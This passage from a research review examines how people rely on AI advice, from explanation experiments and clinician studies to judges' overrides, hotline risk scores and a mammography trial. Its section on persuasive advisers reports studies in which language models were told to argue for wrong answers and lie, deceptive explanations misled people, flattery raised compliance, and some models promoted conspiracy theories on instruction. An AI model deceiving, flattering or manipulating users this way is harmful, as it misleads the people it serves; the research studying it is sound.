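Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw its explanation were about 5% more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that after seeing a few obvious errors, people learned to rely on it less.

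The researchers also designed an explanation that adapted to the AI's confidence. When the AI was confident, the explanation highlighted only the evidence for its answer. Otherwise, it also highlighted the evidence for the alternative. People agreed less often with the uncertain recommendations, but their overall accuracy did not rise. In each set of reviews, the AI was right on 18 of the 25 it was less confident about, so someone who ignored its advice on all 25 would have to get more than 18 right alone to do better than by following it. The AI was also wrong on one of the 25 reviews it was more confident about, and there the explanation highlighted only the evidence for the wrong answer.

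Participants had good reason to try to do better than the AI, because they learned after each review whether they had been right and earned five cents for each right answer, plus at least 50 cents more if their accuracy exceeded 90%. Yet even when one of the researchers wrote better adaptive explanations by hand, people judging beer reviews were not significantly more accurate than those who saw only the AI's confidence, although more of them found its assistance useful (70% compared with 57%).

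### Explanations that reduce under-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues got a more encouraging result with fake hotel reviews. They measured both the acceptance of right corrections (RAIR) and the rejection of wrong ones (RSR). About 100 people saw only the AI's answer, and another 99 also saw the words that had influenced it:

| | RAIR | RSR | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
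| Answer only | 30% | 72% | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Answer with highlighted words | 39% | 69% | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Participants who saw the highlighted words accepted more right corrections and rejected wrong ones about as often. Their switch rate was roughly 34%, compared with 29% in the other group. RAIR and RSR summed to 1.08 rather than 1.01, so the additional switching was slightly better than random. This evidence is weak, because the rise in RAIR was only just statistically significant and the two groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly. The change in accuracy from first to final answer did differ significantly, but partly because the group with highlights happened to start lower.

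It is hard to say whether these people followed the AI too little. The AI was right on only half of the reviews they saw, so following it every time would have made them slightly less accurate than ignoring it. But the same behaviour would be much too cautious if the AI were right 86% of the time, its usual accuracy. If people handled disputes in the same way and the AI's errors were unrelated to theirs, their accuracy would rise from 55% to about 64% with the answer only and 68% with highlights, far below the 86% they could get by always following it.

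### Making an answer cheap to check

Highlighting shows people which words influenced the AI, but it doesn't prove that a review is fake. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) argues that explanations help when they reduce the work of checking an answer. Participants had to find the correct exit from a maze, and an AI predicted which one it was. The researchers could make the task harder by enlarging the maze, and could vary how easy the explanation was to follow.

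Solving a large maze takes effort, so people are tempted to accept the exit an AI recommends. If the AI also shows its route, a person can trace it instead of searching the whole maze. In these experiments, explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze. If checking takes about as much work as solving the maze, people have little reason to look closely at an explanation.

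This may account for some of the failures. For example, the explanations that He and colleagues added to their logic questions brought no clear benefit, and someone who cannot solve a logic question may also struggle to judge an argument about it. The rectangle that a fracture program draws falls somewhere between a route and an argument, because it saves the doctor from searching the whole image but the doctor still has to judge whether the line inside it is a fracture.

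In most real tasks, people can't verify an AI's recommendation by checking its explanation, as they can by tracing a route through a maze. A lender can't verify a prediction that an applicant will repay, because the information on the screen doesn't determine whether they will.

### Agreement and accuracy among clinicians

Most of these participants were online workers doing unfamiliar tasks. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, instead compared four studies in which a total of more than 300 clinicians made diagnoses before and after seeing an AI's advice:

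| Task | Clinicians | Final agreement with AI | Switches to AI's answer, per 100 recommendations | Odds of a right diagnosis, after ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 81% | 7 | 1.21 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 21 | 79% | 10 | 1.61 |
| Spinal X-rays | 7 | 72% | 19 | 2.00 |
| Knee MRI scans | 12 | 71% | 3 | 1.06 |

The odds of a right diagnosis are the number of right diagnoses divided by the number of wrong ones. In the last column, a value of 1 means the advice made no difference, and a value of 2 means it doubled the odds, for example by raising accuracy from 80% to about 89%.

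Agreement was highest for endoscopy, where the advice raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by 21%. Agreement was nine percentage points lower for spinal X-rays, where the advice doubled those odds. Clinicians agreed with the AI almost equally often on spinal X-rays and knee scans, but the advice hardly affected knee diagnoses. Most of the agreement on knee scans existed before the radiologists saw any advice.

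The number of switches was a better guide to improvement than agreement was. The more often clinicians switched to the AI's answer, the more their diagnoses improved, because in all four studies most of those switches were to right answers. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues propose a related measure, the influence index, which is the rise in agreement after advice, adjusted for chance. It ranks the four tasks in the same order as the last column. But it counts switches to wrong and right answers equally, so a persuasive AI that was usually wrong when it disagreed with clinicians would also score highly.

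Explanations did not clearly help the clinicians. When specialists saw only the AI's diagnosis of a knee scan, they agreed with it 73% of the time, and 7% of the diagnoses they agreed with were wrong. When the AI also highlighted the parts of the scan that had influenced it, they agreed 70% of the time, and 15% of those diagnoses were wrong. But only half of the scans came with explanations, so those scans may have been harder.

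On the heart tracings, novices changed about a quarter of their diagnoses after seeing the AI's advice, always to match it. The written explanations that followed prompted changes in fewer than a tenth of cases. The cardiologist who wrote them had deliberately made 40% wrong or partly irrelevant, so ignoring them was often sensible.

These studies overlap with the seven clinical studies compared earlier on RAIR and RSR, so they offer a new comparison but not independent evidence. The best result comes from the smallest group, seven orthopaedic surgeons.

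### Hundreds of experiments combined

A meta-analysis pools results from many experiments, which makes it less dependent on any one task. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) built a system of AI agents that finds new experiments, extracts their results and updates the averages. Its October 2026 version covers 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI. Their conventional meta-analysis, published in 2024, covered 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI.

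Both express results as Hedges' *g*, which puts different tasks on a common scale:

$$g \approx \frac{\text{average score with AI} - \text{average score in the comparison}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

If people's accuracy on a task typically varies by about 10 percentage points, a *g* of 0.5 is a gain of about 5 points.

| People with AI, compared with | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
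| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, then, AI helps people, but people with AI do worse than the better of the two alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example from the 2024 analysis in which both results appear in one experiment. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%, which is 14 points better than people alone but 4 points worse than the AI alone.

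The result depends heavily on which partner is better. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the 2024 analysis found that when people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (+0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the losses came in decision tasks, while combinations did better than either partner at creating content. It also notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall loss or gain against the better partner, which might have meant the problem was fading. The 2026 figure does not support that idea, at least for generative AI.

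The comparison with the better partner is demanding because it uses the results to decide which partner was better. If the two are about equally good, one will score higher by chance, and the combination has to beat that lucky score. The comparison also rests on much less evidence than the one with people alone, since only 54 of the experiments in the 2026 analysis measured how well the AI did alone. Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results shrinks the loss from −0.35 to −0.20.

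The pooled experiments include other setups besides fixed recommendations, and they measure speed and creative quality as well as accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over people alone when the AI provided explanations. This need not contradict Bansal and colleagues, because an explanation that makes people follow a more accurate AI more often will bring them closer to its accuracy. Combinations of people and AI also did better, relative to the better of the two alone, when each handled different parts of a task. Both patterns come from comparing different experiments, so other differences between those experiments may explain them.

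### Whether people follow AI too little

These averages seem to support the view that people mostly follow AI too little. When people use an AI that outperforms them and still do worse than it does alone, as with the hotel reviews, the income predictions and the knee scans, they would have done better by accepting all its recommendations.

But whether people rely too little on AI depends on the people and the particular AI. Bansal and colleagues made the AI about as accurate as people, and the reanalysis of their law-school questions by Guo and colleagues found that participants relied on it slightly too much. Reliance also varied widely among clinicians. Radiologists reading knee scans rejected most valid corrections, while surgeons reading spinal X-rays accepted most of them, so a hospital that urged both groups to comply more would be addressing a problem the surgeons hardly had.

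It is also hard to tell from the experiments how often people would follow AI at work. Researchers often set the AI's error rate themselves, and participants have little time to learn it. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants had two practice reviews and no information about the AI's accuracy. Caution towards an unfamiliar adviser is reasonable, but after months of good advice it might fade or turn into a habit of accepting everything.

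Participants are often less skilled than the people who would use such tools. Vaccaro and colleagues found that online workers gained less from AI than other participants, so experiments with them may understate how much AI can help professionals. The stakes were also low. Zhang's participants earned five cents for a correct prediction and lost two for a wrong one, and the clinicians diagnosed old cases in an online questionnaire. A doctor with a patient waiting may check the advice more carefully because a mistake could do harm, or less carefully because time is short.

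## Experiments with advisers that argue their case

Unlike a label or a heatmap, a chat assistant can defend its answer, respond to doubts and try another argument if the first one fails. This might expose mistakes, because questioning can reveal a weak argument, or it might persuade people to accept a wrong answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments on how people respond to such advisers over several conversations.

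### Five conversations with one adviser

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. In one question, they had to imagine Earth shrunk to the size of a billiard ball and decide whether it or the ball had the smoother surface. The questions were hard enough that students in a preliminary test got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing.

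Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, spending up to five minutes on each question, and answered them again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 model. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. Participants knew only that they were talking to "an advisor" that might not always be correct.

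In the first four conversations, the adviser built a track record by arguing for the right answer in all four, two or none, depending on the group. It took the participant's side in exactly two of the four, so people could not judge it by how often it agreed with them. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against the participant's answer. The main measure was the switch rate, which is how often people then adopted the adviser's answer.

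### What feedback changed

In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation, while another 128 students in Experiment 2 did not. In both experiments, the last question was one the participant had been very unsure about. The adviser was right about it for roughly half of the participants, regardless of its earlier record.

| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | Switched on the last question, with feedback | Switched on the last question, without feedback |
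|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Students relied less on an adviser with a bad record only when they received feedback. Even with feedback, 61% followed an adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row. Given how unsure they were, only about 40% would have switched by chance.

Judged by compliance on the last question, all three advisers in Experiment 2 would have seemed equally good. Compliance in the earlier conversations was more informative. When the adviser and the student disagreed, the adviser that was always right persuaded the student 83% of the time and the one that was always wrong did so 53% of the time, probably because students were surer of their answers to these questions and could resist some false arguments. But resisting an argument did not make students warier of the adviser, since they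 followed its advice just as readily on the last question. A compliance rate of 53% would also be hard to interpret outside an experiment, because it could equally come from a good adviser with stubborn users.

High compliance also did not make people more accurate. In Experiment 1, students switched their answers on 79% of the last questions, and their accuracy fell from 51% to 47%. They accepted 76% of the adviser's correct corrections (their RAIR) but kept only 18% of their own correct answers when the adviser was wrong (their RSR). These two rates add up to 0.94, about what blind switching would produce.

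Jones and colleagues found that compliance was high from the first conversation and fell only when feedback exposed errors. They had expected people to be cautious at first and to trust the adviser more as it proved reliable. A high rate among new users may therefore reflect what they assume about AI in general, since they have no evidence yet about the particular system.

### Talking people out of right answers

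Experiment 3 tested whether these results depended on people being unsure. It randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. The last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer, so every switch was a case of over-reliance. Some students got only a one-line hint that named an answer, much like the fixed recommendations in earlier experiments.

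| | Gave up the right answer after a conversation | Gave up the right answer after a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback, adviser always right before | 67% | 25% |
| Feedback, adviser always wrong before | 21% | 6% |
| No feedback, adviser always right before | 38% | 19% |
| No feedback, adviser always wrong before | 48% | 16% |

Overall, 42% of students gave up the right answer after a conversation, compared with 17% after a hint. Without feedback, the adviser that had always been wrong persuaded students at least as often as the one that had always been right (48% versus 38%, a difference that may be due to chance).

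Feedback also had a drawback, because students who had learned that the adviser was right four times out of four were the most likely to follow it when it was wrong. They had learned from feedback how much to trust the adviser overall, but not which answer was wrong. In hindsight they over-relied on it, but by Fok and Weld's strategy-graded standard, which judges reliance by what a person could have expected, following an adviser with a perfect record was reasonable.

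A good record increased compliance with both hints and conversations, and the main analysis found no clear difference between the two increases. So the students may have learned only whether the adviser's answer was worth following, and the conversations may not have built any special rapport. The conversations made the advice more persuasive whatever the adviser's record.

### AI advisers and human advisers

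In Experiment 4, 263 adults recruited online received advice from either GPT-5 (a newer OpenAI model) or another participant. The human advisers had answered the questions themselves and got the same instructions as GPT-5 to argue for an assigned answer. Everyone who received advice also received feedback, and the advisers had been right either every time or half the time.

Across the five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. They already agreed with the AI more often in the first conversation, before either kind of adviser had a record. On the last question, the AI persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, so a good record hardly helped them.

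This may be because the human advisers often explained right answers badly. They made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they argued for the right answer, compared with about 5% for the AI. One said that Mount Everest "isn't even a mile tall". Someone who hears that may doubt the adviser even after learning the answer was right.

On the last question, people adopted the AI's answer 78% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. With human advisers, they did so 65% and 33% of the time. If right and wrong advice were equally common, as the researchers intended, people would get about 58% of answers right after talking to the AI and 66% after talking to a person. This difference in accuracy may be due to chance, but ranking the advisers by compliance would have put the AI clearly ahead.

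### Where the truth had an advantage

People may still find true arguments more convincing than false ones. To test this, Jones and colleagues combined conversations from all four experiments, using only those in which the adviser's record could not explain the result. The AI won 81% of its disagreements with people when it was right and 71% when it was wrong.

That advantage was larger when people were more confident in their own answer. The researchers estimated that for someone who was 50% confident, a true argument was only about one percentage point more likely to succeed than a false one. At 90% confidence, the advantage was about 17 points, mainly because people who were confident and right were harder to mislead. One-line hints showed no such advantage, so the exchange of arguments seems to have mattered.

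This offers limited protection because people often ask an assistant about things they don't know. In these experiments, participants gave only 21% of their first answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

Part of the advantage may also have come from the AI conceding more often when it argued for a false answer. It did so in 8% of those conversations, but in only one of the 1,467 in which it argued for a true answer. Excluding all the conversations in which it conceded narrows the gap to 81% against 73%, which is just small enough that it could be due to chance. GPT-5 never conceded.

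The AI would also usually have given the true answer if asked neutrally, so it may just argue better for answers it would choose itself. If so, people would have less protection when the AI is sincerely mistaken, which is how an ordinary assistant usually goes wrong.

### Ratings and behaviour

After the last conversation, participants rated how likely they would be to follow the adviser in a real situation and how often it had been wrong, both on a scale from 1 to 7:

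| Adviser's record | Would follow, with feedback | Would follow, without feedback | Often wrong, with feedback | Often wrong, without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 4.1 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Right half the time | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Always wrong | 2.5 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

In Experiment 1, where people received feedback, they clearly identified the worst adviser in their ratings, even though most had just followed it on the last question. In Experiment 2, where they received no feedback, people noticed that the adviser that was always right made fewer mistakes, but they didn't distinguish between one that was right half the time and one that was always wrong. There was also no clear difference in how willing they were to follow the three advisers.

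Ratings were therefore somewhat more sensitive to the adviser's quality than behaviour was. Holland and colleagues found the reverse in their colour-identification task, so a team can't assume that either measure will be more sensitive in a new setting.

People were also poor at working out why an adviser was wrong. In Experiment 1, participants whose adviser was always wrong thought it about equally likely that the adviser had made errors (5.7 out of 7) and that someone had told it to mislead them (5.9). The model could answer the questions correctly when it wasn't told to give wrong answers.

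An AI that flattered the participant in its first message was also more likely to persuade them, even after the researchers accounted for how the participant had opened the conversation. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not be why participants agreed. If it is, an assistant could raise its compliance rate by flattering users, without improving its answers.

### How far the results apply

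The finding that people who get no feedback ignore an adviser's record comes only from psychology students at one American university, who talked to GPT-4.5, a model OpenAI has since withdrawn. Experiment 4 used a more varied group and a newer model, but all its participants received feedback.

The set-up also made persuasion easier in some ways. The researchers chose questions that few people could answer, paid nothing for right answers and told the AI to persuade. In Experiment 1, conversations lasted just over a minute on average, and participants had all five in a single session. An ordinary assistant can say it is unsure, and someone who uses it for months may discover its errors when a recipe fails or a colleague disagrees. But many questions people ask will never produce such clear feedback.

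### Honest and deceptive argument in other experiments

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid participants for right answers on a quiz of ten two-option questions. Participants took the quiz either alone or while chatting with a persuader, which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person who earned money for successful persuasion. The persuader argued for the right answer to about half of the questions and for the wrong answer to the rest. A follow-up study used DeepSeek v3 as the persuader.

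| Persuader | Accuracy alone | When it argued for right answers | When it argued for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 70% | 78% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70% | 82% | 55% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75% | 84% | 58% |

People followed Claude's advice more often than human persuaders' advice (68% compared with 60%), so Claude helped them more when it was right and harmed them more when it was wrong. Averaged over right and wrong advice, accuracy was about 69% with Claude and 70% with a human persuader, the same as for people working alone, so the extra compliance brought no gain in accuracy. Claude's heavier use of words such as "absolutely" and "completely" may explain part of its persuasiveness.

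These participants became warier over time. Compliance with Claude's wrong advice fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while compliance with its right advice showed no clear decline. People who had remained confident in a right answer despite Claude's arguments also followed its advice less often afterwards (61% of the time, down from 73%). The students in Experiment 2 did not become warier. The money at stake or the longer quiz may explain the difference.

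False explanations can mislead people even without a conversation. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with GPT-3, a much older model. In it, 1,192 people rated news headlines or trivia from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), before and after seeing an AI's verdict. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true headlines by 1.72. Adding a false explanation moved these beliefs a further 0.32 and 0.72 points in the same directions. For false headlines, explanations were less convincing when their reasons did not logically support the verdict, so some people evidently noticed bad reasoning. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) also found that the way an explanation is framed can sustain people's trust in an AI's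 wrong answers.

Newer models can also mislead people, but their behaviour depends on how developers and users instruct them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. GPT-4o, with its usual safeguards, raised belief by about 12 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by about 13 when it argued against. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, it still lowered belief by 11 points but raised it by only about 5, partly because it sometimes refused to argue for the theory.

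In the last of these studies, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all raised belief in conspiracy theories when told to. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction, and belief fell by 14 points. In the first two studies, people thought the AI gave stronger arguments when it promoted the theory than when it argued against it. In the paper's combined analysis of all four studies, however, people rated the AI higher overall when it argued against the theory, so it is unclear which side generally gets better ratings. Either way, the ratings would not show whether people had moved towards the truth.

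### Adding an opposing adviser

A single persuasive adviser gives people only one side of the case. *Confirmation bias* describes earlier work in which a single AI argued to a judge, either a person or another model, for an answer that was right half the time. Stronger models got judges to agree more often and made them less accurate.

People may judge more accurately when they hear both sides of an argument. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using Claude Opus 4.5 and little-known scientific topics. When one copy of the model argued for an answer, people's accuracy stayed about the same (51% before and 49% after). When two copies argued for opposite answers, accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. However, the people who saw both sides had started below chance, which left them more room to improve.

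*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) offers a more even comparison, because its groups started with about the same accuracy. Among people whose views on COVID-19 matched the scientific consensus, accuracy in judging claims about the disease fell from 63% to 56% in the group that heard from one AI adviser and rose from 64% to 71% in the group that heard two debate.

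## Agreement and override rates in hospitals, courts and public agencies

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers knew the right answer to every question, but organisations that use AI advice in their daily work often don't. A hospital may not learn for years that a doctor missed a cancer, and a court finds out whether a defendant would be re-arrested only if a judge releases them. But the software logs every recommendation that staff accept or override, so managers have far more data on compliance than on whether it did any good.

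### Medication alerts

Many hospitals use prescribing software that warns doctors about problems such as dangerous doses or harmful drug combinations. Doctors often override these alerts. Poly, Islam and colleagues note in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020) that rising override rates have led to concerns about patient safety. But a high override rate could mean that the alerts are bad, that the doctors are careless or that they are using sound judgment.

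Suppose three hospitals each log 100 alerts, and the doctors at each override 90 of them. An alert is relevant if the doctor should act on it, and an override is justified if the alert was irrelevant:

| | Relevant alerts | Relevant alerts heeded | Justified overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 8 | 8 | 90 of 90 (100%) |
| Hospital B | 8 | 0 | 82 of 90 (91%) |
| Hospital C | 60 | 10 | 40 of 90 (44%) |

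Hospital A has bad alerts and doctors who handle them well. Hospital C has much better alerts, but its doctors ignore most of the relevant ones. At Hospital B, 91% of overrides are justified even though the doctors missed every relevant alert. When most alerts are irrelevant, a doctor who dismisses them all unread will usually be justified, so a hospital also needs to know how many of the relevant alerts its doctors heeded.

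Reviewers can judge whether an alert was relevant by comparing it with the patient's record. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* reports such a review for 20 drugs whose alerts doctors frequently overrode. The reviewers examined 200 alerts that doctors had overridden and 182 that they had not, and judged only 28 of the 382 clinically relevant. So at least 172 of the 200 overridden alerts were irrelevant, as were at least 154 of the 182 that doctors heeded. If the hospital had pressed doctors to comply more, they would probably have heeded more irrelevant alerts. However, the reviewers chose these drugs because they expected the alerts to be less relevant, so the hospital's other alerts may have been better.

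Judging an override takes medical expertise. For *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, a researcher collected data from patients' records on 300 overridden warnings about drugs that can damage the kidneys. A physician then reviewed each case, and a third reviewer helped settle disagreements. The reviewers agreed closely (0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). They mainly measured the share of overrides that were clinically justifiable, which doesn't show whether doctors also followed bad warnings. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) aimed to assess both the overrides and whether the software should have shown the alerts at all.

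### Wrong risk scores at a child-welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County's tool for assessing reports of child abuse, discussed earlier, accidentally gave child-welfare staff false information about families. Researchers could not ethically have done this on purpose to see whether staff noticed. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines how staff responded.

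Workers on the county's hotline decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them the tool, which rates each call from 1 to 20. It estimates the risk that each child will be placed in care outside the home and the risk that someone will call about the child again, then shows the highest score for any child in the family. If the score for out-of-home care is 18 or more, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

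The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the calculation could omit parts of a family's history. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores the tool should have shown. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

Workers investigated about 45% of calls both before and after the tool arrived, probably because the county investigates as many as its resources allow. But they chose different calls afterward. Among calls that qualified for the mandatory label under the recalculated scores, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

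Workers investigated 66% of all the calls that the tool labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those given that label because of the fault, so they must have investigated more than 66% of the correctly labelled calls. The tool gave no sign of which labels were wrong, so workers must have noticed something in the call or the family's records. A manager who saw only the 66% figure might worry that staff were defying a third of the tool's strongest recommendations, without knowing that they overrode wrong labels more often than correct ones.

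Workers were even better at spotting scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that the tool had underrated and about 30% of the others. They investigated calls that deserved the mandatory label about equally often whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. This suggests that the score made no difference to how they handled these calls, which is hard to reconcile with the jump from 58% to 71% when the tool arrived. The underrated families may have differed from the rest in ways that made the risk easier to see.

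The 57% is not a rate of over-reliance. Most of the errors were small, so many of the wrongly labelled families were probably still at fairly high risk. Workers also have to consider things the score leaves out, such as what the caller said and whether the county has recently investigated the family. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that workers may therefore trust the score as a measure of risk without following it. The recalculated score is also only a prediction, so a worker who acts in line with it may still be wrong about the child.

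The investigations provide some independent evidence. In each one, a social worker visits the family and decides whether to offer services. Among investigated calls with displayed scores between 11 and 15, more than half of the underrated ones led to services, compared with 15% of the others. The hotline workers therefore seem to have identified families who needed help. But nobody visited the families whose calls they turned down, so the records cannot show how many of those families had children at risk.

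These workers also had advantages that others may lack. They could look up the correct information in the county's records, and they had learned the job before the score was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether staff who started after the tool arrived would do as well.

### Judges who override a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, reached a much less favorable view of human overrides. They studied 37,855 cases in a large American city, in which 62 judges decided whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm rated each defendant's risk of missing a court date and of being arrested for a new crime. It recommended detention for the 16% with the highest score for new crime and release for everyone else. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release, 54% of its recommendations to detain, and 18%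 of all recommendations.

The law allowed the judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be re-arrested, which the researchers call misconduct. The recorded outcome is therefore close to what the judges were supposed to predict, which reduces outcome measurement error.

An override doesn't necessarily mean that a judge disagrees with the algorithm about who is dangerous. A lenient judge who releases the 95% of defendants with the lowest scores overrides the algorithm in 11% of cases, because it recommends releasing only 84%, but still ranks defendants exactly as it does. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

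$$\text{effect of judge } j\text{'s discretion} = M_j - M_{\text{alg}}(R_j)$$

Here $R_j$ is the share of defendants the judge releases, $M_j$ is the share of those released who commit misconduct, and $M_{\text{alg}}(R_j)$ is the share who would commit misconduct if the court released the same number of defendants in order of score, lowest first. A positive result means the judge's choices led to more misconduct than the algorithm's would have.

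The algorithm would have released some defendants whom the judge detained, and nobody knows whether they would have committed misconduct. The share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes that all or none of those defendants would have.

Angelova and colleagues narrowed this range by using the way the court assigns cases. Judges work in rotating shifts, so it is close to random which of them a defendant gets at a particular time, and different judges see similar defendants. Yet their release rates range from just over 70% to more than 95%. The method has four steps:

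1. Take all the defendants at or below a certain risk score.
2. For each judge, plot the share of these defendants released against the misconduct rate among those released.
3. Fit a straight line through the judges' points and extend it to a release rate of 100%, where no outcomes would be missing. The misconduct rate at that point is the estimate for the whole group.
4. Repeat this for other risk scores, which gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at different release rates.

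Because many judges release nearly everyone with a low score, the line doesn't have to extend far beyond the data.

The researchers estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm at the same release rate. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random, but that figure is uncertain, with a standard error of 14 points. The main result held when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only new arrests, and when they weighted offences by the harm they cause. Using a more cautious method, which extends the line only as far as the most lenient judge and allows for the best and worst cases beyond that, they still estimate that at least 87% of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

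More compliance would have helped here, at least if it meant following the algorithm's ranking of defendants. The judges received a written report with some facts the algorithm didn't use, such as a detailed description of the charges and any concerns pretrial officers had noted. But they usually decided from this report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant questions. The hotline workers in Allegheny County had much more information. They also had an easier task, since they had to notice when a tool had malfunctioned, while the judges had to outperform one that was working properly.

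About 10% of the judges outperformed the algorithm, but their override rates would not have identified them. Angelova and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often judges overrode the algorithm and how well they did. Better and worse judges also overrode it for defendants who looked similar on the factors it used. They seem to have differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse ones said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

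If the court made all its judges follow the algorithm, it would improve most of their decisions but lose what the best judges add. It couldn't easily exempt the best judges, because most estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them.

Judges may also comply for reasons unrelated to the quality of the advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which judges saw recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommendations of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, perhaps because a judge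 who follows a recommendation has an excuse if the defendant later commits a crime.

### A trial that counted cancers

Another way to evaluate AI advice is to compare what happens to people with and without it, regardless of how often anyone follows it. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) did this in a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI was used to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and to help them find suspicious areas.

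| | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Screening with AI caught more cancers without raising more false alarms. The last row matters because it includes cancers that screening missed. When a radiologist wrongly clears a woman, nobody notices at the time, but the cancer may come to light before her next appointment. The researchers therefore had a way to find errors among the women whom radiologists had sent home, while the court had no similar way to find errors among the defendants it detained.

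This kind of evidence is slow and expensive to collect. The last women joined the trial in December 2022, and the results appeared in January 2026. Even with so many participants, each group had only about 80 to 95 cancers between screenings, so the rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher than with standard screening. That range rules out the 20% increase that the researchers had set as their limit, but it doesn't show that AI reduces these cancers.

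The trial also doesn't show whether the radiologists used the AI's advice well. They may have rejected some correct suggestions or accepted some wrong ones, and some of the benefit may have come from how the AI allocated the readings. A hospital can decide whether to adopt the system without knowing this, but to improve how radiologists work with it, the hospital would need to record their judgments before and after they see the AI's suggestions.

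### How regulators read agreement

If staff agree with an AI's recommendations 99% of the time, a vendor may present this as proof that the product works, but a regulator may suspect that nobody is checking them.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, addresses this concern. High-risk AI systems must allow the people overseeing them to stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a system's output) and to disregard or override that output. The article doesn't define what rate of agreement would be too high.

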